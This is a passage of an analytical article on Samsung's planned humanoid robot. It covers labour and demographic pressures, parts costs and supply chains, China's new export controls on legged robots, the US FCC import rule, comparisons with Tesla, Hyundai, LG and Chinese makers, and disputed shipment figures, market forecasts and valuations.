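The union also has limited power over where Hyundai starts using Atlas. The company plans to begin at its plant in the US state of Georgia, which an agreement with a Korean union would not cover. According to 이's Newsway article, the robot will start there in 2028 with parts sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them.

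Samsung has a much shorter history with unions. It resisted them for decades, until Lee Jae-yong promised in 2020 to end that policy. Samsung Electronics had its first strike in 2024, over pay and leave. Since March 2026, a change in South Korean labour law has also let unions strike over some management decisions that affect working conditions. A union probably could not stop Samsung from buying robots, but it could bargain over any layoffs or transfers that followed.

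Samsung has promoted its plans mainly as a source of efficiency, safety and new jobs. The March announcement mentions working conditions only in connection with safety. In July, Roh promised that Samsung companies would create 200,000 jobs in the Yeongnam region, which includes Gumi, by investing 60 trillion won there, or 300 million won per job. Kong's article has no breakdown of the jobs, and the total covers shipbuilding, batteries and electronic components as well as robots, so the promise is weak evidence that the humanoid line will employ many people.

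Workers also have reason to expect pressure to cut costs. The DX division had an operating loss of 800 billion won ($556 million) in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker posts record earnings as customers rush for long-term supply deals*. 황 and 박 link Samsung's interest in automation to the need to restore the division's profits, but the loss came mainly from expensive components. Even under the favourable assumptions above, Samsung would need the savings from about 33,000 humanoids to cover a year of losses at that rate.

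### The shrinking workforce

The main argument for the robots is that South Korea is running out of workers. The country had 36.7 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2022. Its statistics office projected in 2023 that this number would fall by 3.3 million within ten years and reach 16.6 million by 2072, less than half the 2022 figure. Women were having an average of 0.75 children in 2024, well below the 2.1 or so needed for a stable population. Immigration or later retirement could slow the decline, but more births now would add no workers for at least 15 years.

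On this view, humanoids would often take jobs that no worker will be available to fill. Samsung could introduce robots as people retire, without laying anyone off. Young people would still have fewer factory jobs to apply for, but their number would also be falling.

The loss of workers is too large for humanoids to offset soon. A loss of 3.3 million people in ten years is about 330,000 a year, of whom roughly 70% would have had jobs. If each humanoid did the work of two people, South Korea would need about 115,000 new ones every year. Makers shipped just over 16,000 worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. South Korea also had more than 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, the highest rate in the world, so it has already automated many of the easier jobs.

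The argument is also weaker for Samsung and Hyundai than for the country as a whole. When Hyundai advertised 400 factory jobs in 2023, so many people applied that its recruitment website could barely handle the traffic. Small suppliers, which pay less, have more trouble finding workers, but they are also the least able to spend $100,000 on a robot and keep it working three shifts a day.

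## Who makes the parts, and what do China's export controls change?

The actuators that move the joints are the most expensive part of a humanoid. Hyundai Mobis, the car-parts company that will make the actuators for Atlas, says they account for more than 60% of a humanoid's material cost. Mobis has a commercial interest in actuators, but other industry estimates are close, at roughly 40 to 60%. Samsung estimates that the hands account for 17 to 31% of the cost, which overlaps with the actuator share because hands contain many small actuators.

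In 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for Tesla's second-generation Optimus robot cost about $46,000. Of that, the actuators would account for roughly $18,000 to $28,000 and the hands for $8,000 to $14,000. The bank estimated that the parts would cost about $131,000 without Chinese suppliers.

These are an outsider's estimates for an older robot, and Samsung's may cost much more or less. If Samsung had to pay the extra $85,000 and added it to the $100,000 price assumed earlier, a South Korean factory would save $50,000 a year per robot instead of $67,000.

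### What goes into a joint

An actuator's motor turns because the current in its coils pushes against magnets, and stronger magnets allow a smaller motor. The gearing is usually a compact gearbox called a reducer. Some designs, especially for legs, instead use a roller screw, which converts the motor's rotation into a straight push, as a car jack does. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and a small circuit board controls the current.

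The countries that lead in these parts differ, and the shares below are approximate.

| Part | Main sources | Can the Samsung group supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | China, over 90% of the strongest type | No |
| Reducers | Japan long led in the most precise type, China is catching up | Probably has to buy them |
| Roller screws | Europe for the most precise, increasingly China | Probably has to buy them |
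| Battery cells | China, at least three quarters, then South Korea and Japan | Yes |
| Camera modules | South Korea, China and others | Yes |
| Main processor | Mostly American designs made in Taiwan | Possibly |

Samsung wants to design more of its own actuators, but it would still need to buy gears, bearings and magnets from other companies. Tesla ran into this problem in April 2025, when China began requiring export licences for some rare-earth magnets. Elon Musk told investors that the rule was affecting Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used in weapons.

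### What Samsung's affiliates can offer

When Samsung set up the RX unit in July, *이재용 삼성의 '로봇' 출사표…"AI 반도체·배터리 등 초격차 역량 총집결"* (박, 2026) presented the project as combining the group's strengths in AI chips, batteries and other fields. Money Today also expected the affiliates to contribute. But a company's ability to make a part does not show that this prototype uses it.

| Company | What it can supply | What reports say about this robot |
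|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDI | Battery cells | They describe the cells, but SDI's role is unconfirmed |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Cameras, capacitors | Its role is unconfirmed |
| Samsung Display | Flexible panels | They mention a flexible display, but the maker is unconfirmed |
| Samsung Electronics' chip division | Memory, image sensors, processors | Its role is unconfirmed |

SDI is the obvious battery supplier. It makes the kind of cells reported for both Samsung's robot and Atlas, but several competitors do too, so the match suggests SDI is the supplier but doesn't prove it. Samsung Display is an equally natural source for the flexible screen.

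Samsung Electro-Mechanics could supply the largest number of parts. *US scrutiny of foreign robots, parts likely to benefit Korean makers* (Nam, 2026) reports that a humanoid needs at least five camera modules and more than 10,000 multilayer ceramic capacitors, tiny components that steady the voltage in a circuit. The capacitors add little to the total cost, since 10,000 at a cent each would cost $100. The cameras are worth more. The company said in July that it would begin making them for humanoids before the end of 2026, but it didn't name the customers.

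In 2025 it also invested in Alva Industries, a Norwegian company that makes small, light motors suitable for robot joints. The investment could eventually fill the group's gap in motors, though not in time for CES.

Samsung's choice of processor is harder to predict. Samsung designs phone chips and makes the memory that any robot computer needs, but many humanoid developers use Nvidia's processors and the software that comes with them. If Samsung used its own chip, it would avoid paying Nvidia but would have to adapt its robot software to that chip.

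### Samsung SDI's business with Atlas

Samsung's affiliate SDI will apparently supply the great majority of the early batteries for Atlas, the robot from Samsung's best-known Korean rival, Hyundai. LG Energy Solution will supply a smaller share, according to 凤凰网科技, which relayed a report by TheElec. *아틀라스 관절 현대모비스, 심장은 삼성SDI·LG엔솔* (이, 2026) names the same two battery makers. According to iNews24, neither Hyundai nor the battery companies have officially confirmed the arrangement.

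The first orders will not be worth much. An Atlas battery has only 1.6% of the capacity of the 84 kWh pack in Hyundai's Ioniq 5 electric car. Hyundai plans to be able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. If all of them were Atlas robots with one battery each, they would need

30,000 × 1.3 kWh = 39,000 kWh,

as much as about 460 of the cars. At a guess of $150 per kWh, that is $6 million a year. With two batteries per robot and three times the price, it would still be only about $35 million, small change for a company with billions of dollars in annual sales. Samsung Electronics owns only about a fifth of SDI, so its share of any profit would be smaller still.

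SDI may gain more from the experience. In February 2025 it agreed with Hyundai and Kia to develop a battery specifically for robots. SDI works on the materials and on fitting the cells into a cramped body, while Hyundai and Kia's robotics laboratory tests the batteries in robots for running time, peak power and lifespan. No one has announced that Atlas will use the battery. An SDI manager also said the company supplies cylindrical cells to at least five humanoid makers, according to 헤럴드경제's *휴머노이드용 전고체 배터리 ‘솔리드스택’ 내년 양산* (2026).

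LG Energy Solution could catch up with Samsung SDI because it may supply Atlas batteries from a plant in Georgia, the state where Hyundai will first put the robot to work. SDI reportedly plans to ship its batteries from Malaysia. Samsung's other affiliates have had less success supplying parts for Atlas. Hyundai Mobis will supply all the actuators, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics is not among the four camera suppliers that 이 names.

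Samsung Electronics has a much bigger deal with Tesla, another rival. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla until 2033. Musk said they would include the AI6, which Tesla intends to use in its cars and Optimus. Most of the chips may go into cars and data centres, but Samsung would profit if Optimus sold well.

### What China will control from 29 December

On 30 November 2026, China's commerce ministry and customs administration published Announcement No. 63, which requires exporters to get a licence for certain legged robots and for related joints, software and technology. The requirement takes effect on 29 December and is separate from the draft controls on AI technologies that China proposed in October.

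The ministry's stated reason is that these products have military as well as civilian uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). It promised to approve applications that meet the requirements and said it had notified some other governments in advance. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, sees the move as part of a wider pattern in which China has extended its controls from rare earths and other minerals to drones and now robots.

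A robot needs a licence if it reaches any one of these limits:

| Feature | Robot with legs | Robot with wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Works reliably in heat or cold | 55 °C or above, −30 °C or below | 55 °C or above, −30 °C or below |
| Two-way radio or satellite link | Any | Any |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
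| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump length | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Climbing height | 30 cm | 80 cm |

For example, the Chinese company Unitree says its four-legged B2 can run at more than 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. That speed alone would bring it under the controls.

China's export controls exempt ordinary humanoids, regardless of weight or speed. The announcement excludes robots with one or two legs unless they can combine into a robot that the controls cover, and TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) confirms this reading. Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) uses robot dogs as its main example. Headlines about "legged robots" can easily mislead readers into thinking that China has restricted its humanoids.

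The exemption doesn't extend to software and technology, where the controls cover everything specially designed for legged robots of any type. The announcement defines a legged robot as one that moves on one or more legs. The software list includes operating systems, simulators and systems for collecting data and training models. The technology list has ten entries, including robot arms, dexterous hands, sensors, navigation and the control of several robots working together. Motion-control technology for basic research is exempt.

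A Chinese company can therefore export a two-legged humanoid without a licence but may need one to export the know-how behind its hands. The announcement does not explain how customs officers should treat software already installed in an exempt robot.

### How much could this hurt Samsung?

The controls are very unlikely to affect the CES prototype. They take effect eight days before the show, and Samsung reportedly plans to ship the robot two weeks before that.

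Later models will need parts in quantity, but the announcement doesn't cover most of them, including reducers, screws, bearings and magnets. The only parts it controls are complete joints that combine the motor, gears, encoder and electronics, and only if they are specially designed for one of the controlled robots. The joints must also exceed both 200 N m of torque and 100 N m per kilogram. A 2 kg joint that produces 250 N m exceeds both limits, but a 3 kg joint with the same torque produces only 83 N m per kilogram, so it needs no licence.

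Finger joints fall far short of these limits. The knuckle in the earlier example needed 0.8 N m, 1/250 of the torque threshold. A knee could reach the threshold, since a 90 kg robot standing on one bent leg, with its weight acting 25 cm from the knee, needs about 220 N m. But the rule doesn't cover joints designed for humanoids. A powerful joint that a Chinese supplier sells for both robot dogs and humanoids would be harder to classify, because officials would have to decide what it was designed for.

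Exempt parts could also arrive late. If a product is close to the control limits, the exporter has to declare that it isn't controlled and give its exact specifications. Customs officers can question the declaration and hold the shipment until they are satisfied. Chinese licensing can also surprise Korean buyers after they have agreed on a price and delivery date and paid a deposit. According to an October ETNews column, the supplier may ask just before shipping for an end-user certificate and a detailed account of what the product is for. Samsung could cope by keeping a few months' stock or approving a second supplier, but both cost money.

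The technology list may matter more. Samsung reportedly has a robotics research hub in China. If engineers there develop hand technology or training software for a legged robot, sending it to Seoul would probably count as an export and require a licence. Samsung could avoid needing a licence by doing that work in Korea, or by limiting the Chinese hub to wheeled robots and general research.

It is uncertain how the controls will affect the supply of parts (박, 2026, *中, 로봇 핵심 부품·기술도 수출통제…29일부터 시행*). *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) reports that shares in Unitree fell after the announcement, so investors apparently expected some harm to Chinese exporters. For Samsung, the larger risk is that China extends the list to reducers or screws, or grants fewer licences for magnets. Nothing in the announcement suggests that China will do either, but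 Samsung has to consider both possibilities because it is planning a factory for the 2030s.

### Will wary buyers turn to Samsung?

The controls don't directly remove any of Samsung's competitors, because Chinese humanoids remain on the market. But they may make buyers nervous about relying on foreign robots. A factory that uses one needs its maker for spare parts and software updates, and 박 notes that a political crisis could interrupt both.

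Robots' cameras and sensors also record their surroundings. 박 warns that a robot in a chip plant could gain access to the production process and equipment layout, which are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. This gives Samsung a reason to use its own robots there, even if a Chinese model is cheaper.

Other manufacturers may apply the same reasoning to Samsung. A competing chipmaker or phone company would be unlikely to want a Samsung robot filming its production lines. Samsung could offer to keep all data on the customer's computers, but the customer would need a way to check that it does. Companies in unrelated industries, such as food or furniture, would have less to fear.

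At first glance, American policy seems to help Samsung. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio, stopped authorising new foreign-made advanced robots for import, citing national security. The rule doesn't name China, but most observers think China is the target. Nam expects Korean makers of components such as cameras to benefit as robot companies look for alternatives to Chinese suppliers.

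The rule also covers complete Korean humanoids, and ETNews reported in September that some Korean companies could no longer export to the United States. One way around the rule is a conditional approval from the US defence or homeland security department. The other is to build the robot in the United States with at least 65% American parts, according to another ETNews article published the same day.

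FCC rules have long let companies import a few unauthorised devices to demonstrate at trade shows, provided they don't sell them. This exception may cover the robot at CES, but selling it in America would be much harder. If the 65% is measured by cost and actuators make up half the cost of the parts, a robot with Korean actuators could not qualify, even if Samsung bought everything else in the United States.

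## How does Samsung compare with its rivals?

Samsung's humanoid will enter a market where a few companies already build thousands of these robots. AgiBot, a start-up in Shanghai, had made 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). By then, Samsung had shown its own robot only in private.

The table compares the main programmes as of 6 December 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated the delivery figures for AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, which cover the first half of 2026. Those for Tesla and Figure cover 2025 and come from another research firm, Omdia, as reported by Fortune (2026).

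| Company and robot | Shown in public | Production | Delivered | Where the robots work | Next dated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, no name yet | Nothing | Prototypes | None | Tests at its Seoul campus | CES, 6 January 2027 |
| Tesla, Optimus | Prototypes since 2022 | Began in 2026 | A few hundred at most in 2025 | Tesla's own sites | Customer deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| Hyundai, Atlas | Product version in January 2026 | Began in 2026 | Not given | Testing and training | Georgia plant, 2028 |
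| LG, CLOiD | Wheeled version in January 2026 | Prototypes | None reported | Trials at its Tennessee plant | Two-legged version, 5 January 2027 |
| Xpeng, Iron | Walking version in November 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Mass production by the end of 2026 |
| Xiaomi, CyberOne and later models | First version in 2022 | Not given | Not given | Trial in its car plant | Wide use in its factories by about 2030 |
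| AgiBot, several models | On sale | 20,000 built by September 2026 | 9,700 | Shows, shops, electronics and car-parts plants | Yearly revenue of over 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) by 2027 |
| Unitree, G1 and others | On sale | Thousands a year | Over 7,000 | Mostly research and education | Not given |
| UBTech, Walker S series | On sale | Hundreds a month planned | About 1,000 | Mostly car and electronics plants | 5,000 robots in 2026 |
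| Figure, Figure 03 | October 2025 | Its own factory | A few hundred at most in 2025 | Earlier model at BMW | Not given |
| 1X, Neo | October 2025 | Orders open since October 2025 | Not given | Homes | First deliveries, promised for 2026 |

### Tesla, Hyundai and LG

Tesla has prepared for the largest volumes. It closed the Model S and Model X car lines in Fremont, California, to make room for its Optimus robot. In October 2026 it announced the first robots that met its standard for mass production. Lambert reports that most of a line designed to make a million robots a year is already in place. Tesla is also building a line in Texas that it hopes will eventually make ten million a year.

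Tesla has not disclosed how many robots its Fremont line produces. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) points out that the company's third-quarter report left the entry for Optimus capacity blank and gave no figures for output, orders or revenue. Elon Musk said the robot has about 10,000 parts and that production can go only as fast as the slowest of them. According to AllMind's transcript of a July earnings call, he told investors that no supply chain existed for such a robot, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself.

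Tesla plans to have its first 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Samsung's data factory in Gumi applies the same idea on a much smaller scale. Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for an older Optimus cost $46,000. At that price, the parts alone for the academy's robots would cost $460 million to $920 million, compared with Tesla's net profit of $787 million for the third quarter.

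Musk also said in July that no humanoid could yet do general tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. That is too sweeping, because research robots such as the one in the T-Rex tests do act on their own, though each does so in only a few tasks. Musk also had an interest in saying it, since he went on to promise that Optimus would be the first humanoid to do general tasks. In October he said that within a month or two Tesla would publish a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed, so the video could come out shortly before CES.

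Musk says large-scale production of Tesla's Optimus should begin around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. His dates tend to slip. In July 2024 he hoped to be producing the robot in quantity for other companies in 2026. If the new date holds, Samsung will have almost a year after CES before Tesla's robots reach outside customers, so it is not as far behind as the size of Tesla's Fremont line suggests.

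Hyundai's timetable for Atlas is the most useful for judging Samsung's because it includes the stages between presenting a robot and using it in a factory. Boston Dynamics presented the product version in January 2026 and has since started building it, 凤凰网科技 reports. It promised the first year's robots to a Hyundai training centre and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Atlas is due to start sorting parts into the right order at Hyundai's plant in Georgia in 2028, and Hyundai wants it to assemble components by 2030.

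Hyundai plans to give its robot a regular factory job two years after the robot's public debut, even though its makers have worked on walking machines for decades. If Samsung takes as long, its humanoid will start regular work in 2029, a year before the company's deadline for AI-driven factories. Samsung might be quicker if its robot uses wheels and starts with an easy task.

LG is the closest match to Samsung, as it is also a Korean appliance maker with its own plants and no humanoid sales. At CES 2026, its wheeled CLOiD robot folded towels and did other housework rather slowly. LG's chief executive, Ryu Jae-cheol, will present its robot plans on 5 January 2027, and the invitation shows CLOiD on two legs.

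Reporters disagree about what LG wants CLOiD for. According to the Yonhap story in Free Press Journal, LG is expected to keep presenting it as a home robot that adds to its appliances, in contrast to Samsung's industrial one. 박 expects LG to move it into manufacturing. LG has been testing CLOiD in its washing machine plant in Tennessee and will probably show it doing real work there some time after CES. LG may well want both uses, since its data factory in Seoul contains mock homes as well as a copy of the Tennessee plant.

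Judging by what outsiders can check, LG is ahead of Samsung so far. LG has shown a robot in public, named the factory where it runs trials and published targets for its training data. Samsung's robot may have the better hand, but the company has shown it only in a few private demonstrations.

### Phone and car makers in China

Three Chinese companies are more like Samsung or Hyundai than like a robotics start-up. Honor, a phone maker that Huawei sold in 2020, won the Beijing humanoid half marathon in April 2026. The research firm IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports that the winning robot navigated the course on its own, as did the robots of 38% of the teams. A 21 km run is a hard test of legs, batteries and cooling, but it doesn't test how well a robot handles objects, which is the skill Samsung is concentrating on.

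IDC also expects phone makers to do well at running AI on the device and at image recognition, and to benefit from their many existing customers. Samsung and its Chinese competitors all have these strengths.

Xiaomi makes phones and, since 2024, electric cars. It showed its first humanoid, CyberOne, in 2022. Its current plan is much like Samsung's, as it is testing robots in its own plant before selling them to others. In March 2026, Xiaomi reported that in a three-hour trial its robots fitted nuts to car parts and got both sides right about 90% of the time. That failure rate is roughly 1,000 times what Kris Hauser of Samsung thinks a factory would accept.

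Xpeng, an electric-car maker, presented a new version of its Iron robot in November 2025. It walked so smoothly that some viewers suspected a person was inside, so the company cut open the covering of a leg on stage to show that it was a machine. At the time, Xpeng aimed to start mass production by the end of 2026. Lambert, a journalist, considers Xpeng and Boston Dynamics at least as far along as Tesla, despite Musk's claim that nobody is close. His opinion will be hard to test as long as Tesla doesn't publish its production figures.

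### The specialists

AgiBot and Unitree sell most of the world's humanoids. AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, almost twice its total for 2025. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids it shipped in 2025 were full-size, according to IDC figures reported by CGTN (2026). Companies often rent its compact X2 for shows.

AgiBot's larger G2 has wheels and competes more directly with Samsung. Counterpoint Research reports that groups of G2s work on production lines at Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts, and at Longcheer, which builds phones and tablets for other brands. Longcheer's lines have the same kinds of small parts and frequent model changes as Samsung's, so AgiBot is already gaining experience in the industry Samsung knows best.

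Unitree, based in Hangzhou, first became known for its robot dogs. In 2025, humanoids brought in more revenue than its four-legged robots for the first time and made up just over half of the company's total, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. Its main humanoid, the G1, is about 1.3 m tall and sells mostly to universities and schools.

Unitree, whose shares began trading in Shanghai in August 2026, is one of the few profitable humanoid companies. In the first nine months of the year, it earned 387 million yuan on sales of 1,817 million, a margin of 21%.

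UBTech sells fewer robots but puts more of them in factories. It raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It shipped only about 1,000 humanoids in total in the first half, so to meet the target it would have to deliver at least 4,000 Walker S robots in the second. The number it delivers will be a better guide to factory demand than most forecasts. Galbot, which shipped over 1,100 robots in the first half, supplies automated pharmacies and has tested its wheeled robot on production lines at the battery maker CATL.

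The American specialists have attracted a lot of money and sold few robots. Figure is developing robots for both factories and homes, and in September 2025 investors valued it at $39 billion. A month later, 1X started taking orders for its home robot, Neo, at $20,000. The company said its staff could remotely guide Neo through chores it had not yet learned. Samsung holds a small stake in 1X, so it would gain a little if Neo sold well.

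### How many robots, and who buys them?

Research firms disagree widely about how many humanoids the industry has shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares several counts for the first half of 2026, including those from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance. The highest count comes from another Chinese industry body, the Committee of 100. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reported it from a robot conference in Beijing.

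| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | Over 13,000 | Not given |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Not given | 19,100 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Not given | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only |
| Committee of 100 | Not given | Over 40,000, China only |

Part of the gap probably comes from whether researchers count wheeled robots, child-sized robots and those that a company builds for its own use. Robotics & Automation News cites a Counterpoint estimate that Tesla had nearly 5% of the robots installed in 2025, or about 800, while Omdia estimates that it shipped a few hundred at most. Counterpoint may have included robots that Tesla kept for its own use.

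Sources disagree even on which company shipped the most robots in 2025. IDC put AgiBot first with about 5,200, but Unitree announced that it had shipped more than 5,500.

It is safest to judge the trend from one research firm's figures. Counterpoint estimates that makers shipped over 38,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice its figure for all of 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint expects over 50,000 for the full year, which would take about 12,000 more in the last quarter, fewer than makers shipped in the third.

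Only a small share of these robots went to factories. In the first half, according to Counterpoint, more than 60% were used for entertainment, research and producing training data. Another 19% greeted or served customers. Manufacturing accounted for 13%, or about 2,900 robots, and warehouses and logistics for 5%, or about 1,100.

IDC's figures are similar. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that 69% of the robots went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

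Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict both, assigning more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial" uses, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The word "commercial" may explain most of the difference, because a shop that uses a robot to attract customers is a commercial user. Counterpoint's 13% is the better figure for factories because it counts them separately.

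Customers in China bought about 78% of the robots in IDC's count, and Chinese companies made about 95%. All other makers, including Tesla, Figure and Boston Dynamics, therefore shipped only about 1,250 in six months. Samsung is far behind the Chinese leaders, but if it sold 1,000 robots in half a year, it would be among the largest makers outside China.

IDC's average price for humanoid robots fell in a year from around $37,000 to just under $30,000, which is below the estimated cost of the parts in an older Optimus. Small robots for schools and shows pull the average down, so it is a poor guide to what a factory would pay for a full-size machine with good hands. But customers who have seen a humanoid for $30,000 will expect Samsung to explain a much higher price.

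### Who supplies the models, the chips and the money?

Some of the largest technology companies are involved in humanoids without selling one under their own name. Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and sold it in 2017. It has since developed Gemini Robotics, a family of vision-language-action models. In January 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to work with Boston Dynamics on the AI for Atlas. Google has also invested in Apptronik, a humanoid maker in Texas.

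Nvidia sells the computers inside many humanoids and the chips used to train their neural networks, and it offers developers GR00T, a free AI model for robots. It can profit from any maker that buys its hardware, even if that maker later fails.

Amazon could become a major customer. It had more than a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, almost all of them wheeled or fixed machines built for one type of job. It invested in Agility Robotics in 2022 and began testing Agility's Digit humanoid the following year.

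Most of what is known about Apple's and Meta's robot plans comes from Bloomberg. In February 2025 it reported that Meta had set up a humanoid robot team and planned to develop sensors and software that other makers could use. That August it reported that Apple was working on a tabletop robot for 2027, with a screen on a moving arm. Neither report describes a factory humanoid that would compete with Samsung's.

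The suppliers make it easier for Samsung to catch up, because it can buy a robot computer or adapt a published model instead of starting from scratch. Samsung caught up in smartphones in a similar way. It released its first Galaxy S three years after the iPhone, used Google's Android software and became the largest smartphone maker within about two years.

The comparison with Android has limits. Android worked well enough for Samsung to concentrate on hardware, but Hauser says today's general-purpose robot models are not enough on their own. Samsung's rivals can also use these models and chips, so using them would help Samsung keep up more than get ahead.

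### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts for this market differ by a factor of more than 100, mostly because they cover different years and different things.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, April 2026 | Over 510,000 a year by 2030 | Humanoids shipped |
| IDC, autumn 2026 | Over 750,000 a year by 2030 | Humanoids shipped |
| Omdia | About 2.6 million a year by 2035 | Humanoids shipped |
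| Goldman Sachs | $38 billion by 2035 | The humanoid market |
| JPMorgan | $2.5 trillion by 2035 | All robots, including self-driving cars |
| Morgan Stanley | Over $5 trillion by 2050 | Humanoids with their supply chains and services |
| RBC Capital Markets | $9 trillion by 2050 | The most that sellers could possibly earn |

*AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) gives the Omdia forecast, and *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) gives RBC's. The banks' other figures come from 박 and Money Today. Money Today's machine-translated English version mistakenly gives Morgan Stanley's forecast as 5 trillion won, which is only about $3.5 billion. The correct figure is $5 trillion, which matches the 7,100 trillion won given in brackets in the same sentence.

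Morgan Stanley assumed in its estimate that about a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, most of them in industry and commerce. The bank expected slow growth until the mid-2030s and much faster growth after that. The estimate includes repairs, maintenance and parts, so a company that only sold robots could not earn the whole sum.

A rough calculation shows how fast the market would have to grow. Smart Analytics Global expects makers to earn about $1.6 billion from humanoids in 2026. To reach $5 trillion 24 years later, the market would have to multiply each year by

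(5,000 ÷ 1.6)^(1/24) ≈ 1.40,

which is growth of 40% a year. Goldman Sachs's $38 billion by 2035 needs 42% a year for nine years. The two forecasts look wildly different, but they imply nearly the same speed, and the real disagreement is about how long it can last. Very few industries have grown by 40% a year for a quarter of a century.

Morgan Stanley's nearer-term forecast for China, which is easier to check, is for sales of $2 billion in 2026 and $15 billion by 2030, according to a June article from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The forecast includes only robots that makers sell to others, so a humanoid that Samsung built for its own plants would not be counted, however much money it saved.

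### Is the sector overvalued?

Unitree is a good test of the argument because it publishes its accounts. Money Today reported that Unitree's share sale valued the company at about 13 trillion won ($9 billion), well above the expected 9 trillion won. At the pace of its first nine months, Unitree would have annual sales of about 2.4 billion yuan and a profit of about 520 million yuan. The share sale therefore valued it at about 25 times annual sales and nearly 120 times annual profit. If profit quadrupled and the share price stayed the same, the valuation would still be about 29 times annual profit, which is high for a manufacturer.

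Figure's valuation is harder to justify with numbers. Its investors put it at more than four times Unitree's in a year when Figure shipped at most a few hundred robots and Unitree shipped thousands.

The source of the demand is another reason for doubt. Sites that produce training data buy robots to teach other robots, and they will stop if the results disappoint or the investors' money runs out. Theme parks and shops buy robots for their novelty, which wears off. In November 2025, China's economic planning agency warned of a bubble. The country then had more than 150 humanoid makers, many with similar products. According to CGTN, Chinese companies brought out over 330 humanoid models that year. Based on Counterpoint's worldwide count, that averages fewer than 50 robots per model.

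Investors also seem to have had doubts. Yicai's *2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026) links to a story about Unitree's first day of trading, when shares of more than 100 humanoid-related companies fell. A one-day fall is weak evidence, since some shareholders may have sold other robot stocks to buy Unitree's.

Recent forecasts, however, have been too low. Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected about 28,000 humanoid sales in China in 2026. China took 78% of the robots in IDC's figures for the first half. If it took the same share of Counterpoint's nine-month count, it had passed 28,000 by the end of September. IDC raised its forecast for 2030 by almost half between April and the autumn.

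Both views could be right. Sales may keep growing fast while most of today's makers fail and their investors lose money, as happened with railways and internet companies. A wave of failures would hurt Samsung less than a start-up, because Samsung doesn't depend on new investors and could cheaply hire a struggling rival's engineers and buy its patents.

### What Samsung has that others lack

Like Tesla, Hyundai, LG, Xiaomi and Xpeng, Samsung has the advantage of owning factories, which give its robot a place to learn and a first customer. Samsung's factories differ in that they handle smaller parts. Many jobs in its phone plants need skilled fingers, while carmakers can start their robots on bigger and simpler parts. This will help Samsung if its robot's hand is as good as the reports suggest, but if it isn't, the phone plants will be one of the hardest places to begin.

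Samsung also has some advantage in components because it could get batteries, cameras and displays from companies in its group, whereas Tesla had to create its own suppliers. But Samsung still has to buy magnets and probably gears from outside the group, and rivals such as Hyundai can buy the same batteries.

Samsung is best at mass production. It makes more than 200 million phones a year and knows how to keep parts identical across a production run. That skill becomes valuable only once a robot's design is settled. Tesla has most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year but cannot run it at speed, partly because its engineers are still changing the robot's hand. Samsung has spent less on equipment so far and can learn from Tesla's experience.

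The leading Chinese companies have delivered thousands of robots to customers. A maker with 1,000 robots at work can see as many breakdowns in a day as a maker with ten prototypes sees in 100 days, and it learns from each repair which part to strengthen. Samsung will not begin its factory tests until sometime in 2027. Until then, it has to find faults using a small number of machines and what Rainbow Robotics has learned from its own customers.

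Samsung can wait longer than most of its rivals because, unlike a start-up, it does not depend on its robot succeeding. Its yearly sales are more than $200 billion, so even if it had sold every humanoid in the world in 2026, they would have added less than 1%. With so little revenue at stake, the work could also lose its priority, especially while the consumer division is short of profits.

If the RX unit fell behind, the affiliates and the chip division could still earn money from other companies' robots. Samsung's factories could even buy a competitor's humanoid, and the RX unit would then have to justify further spending on its own.
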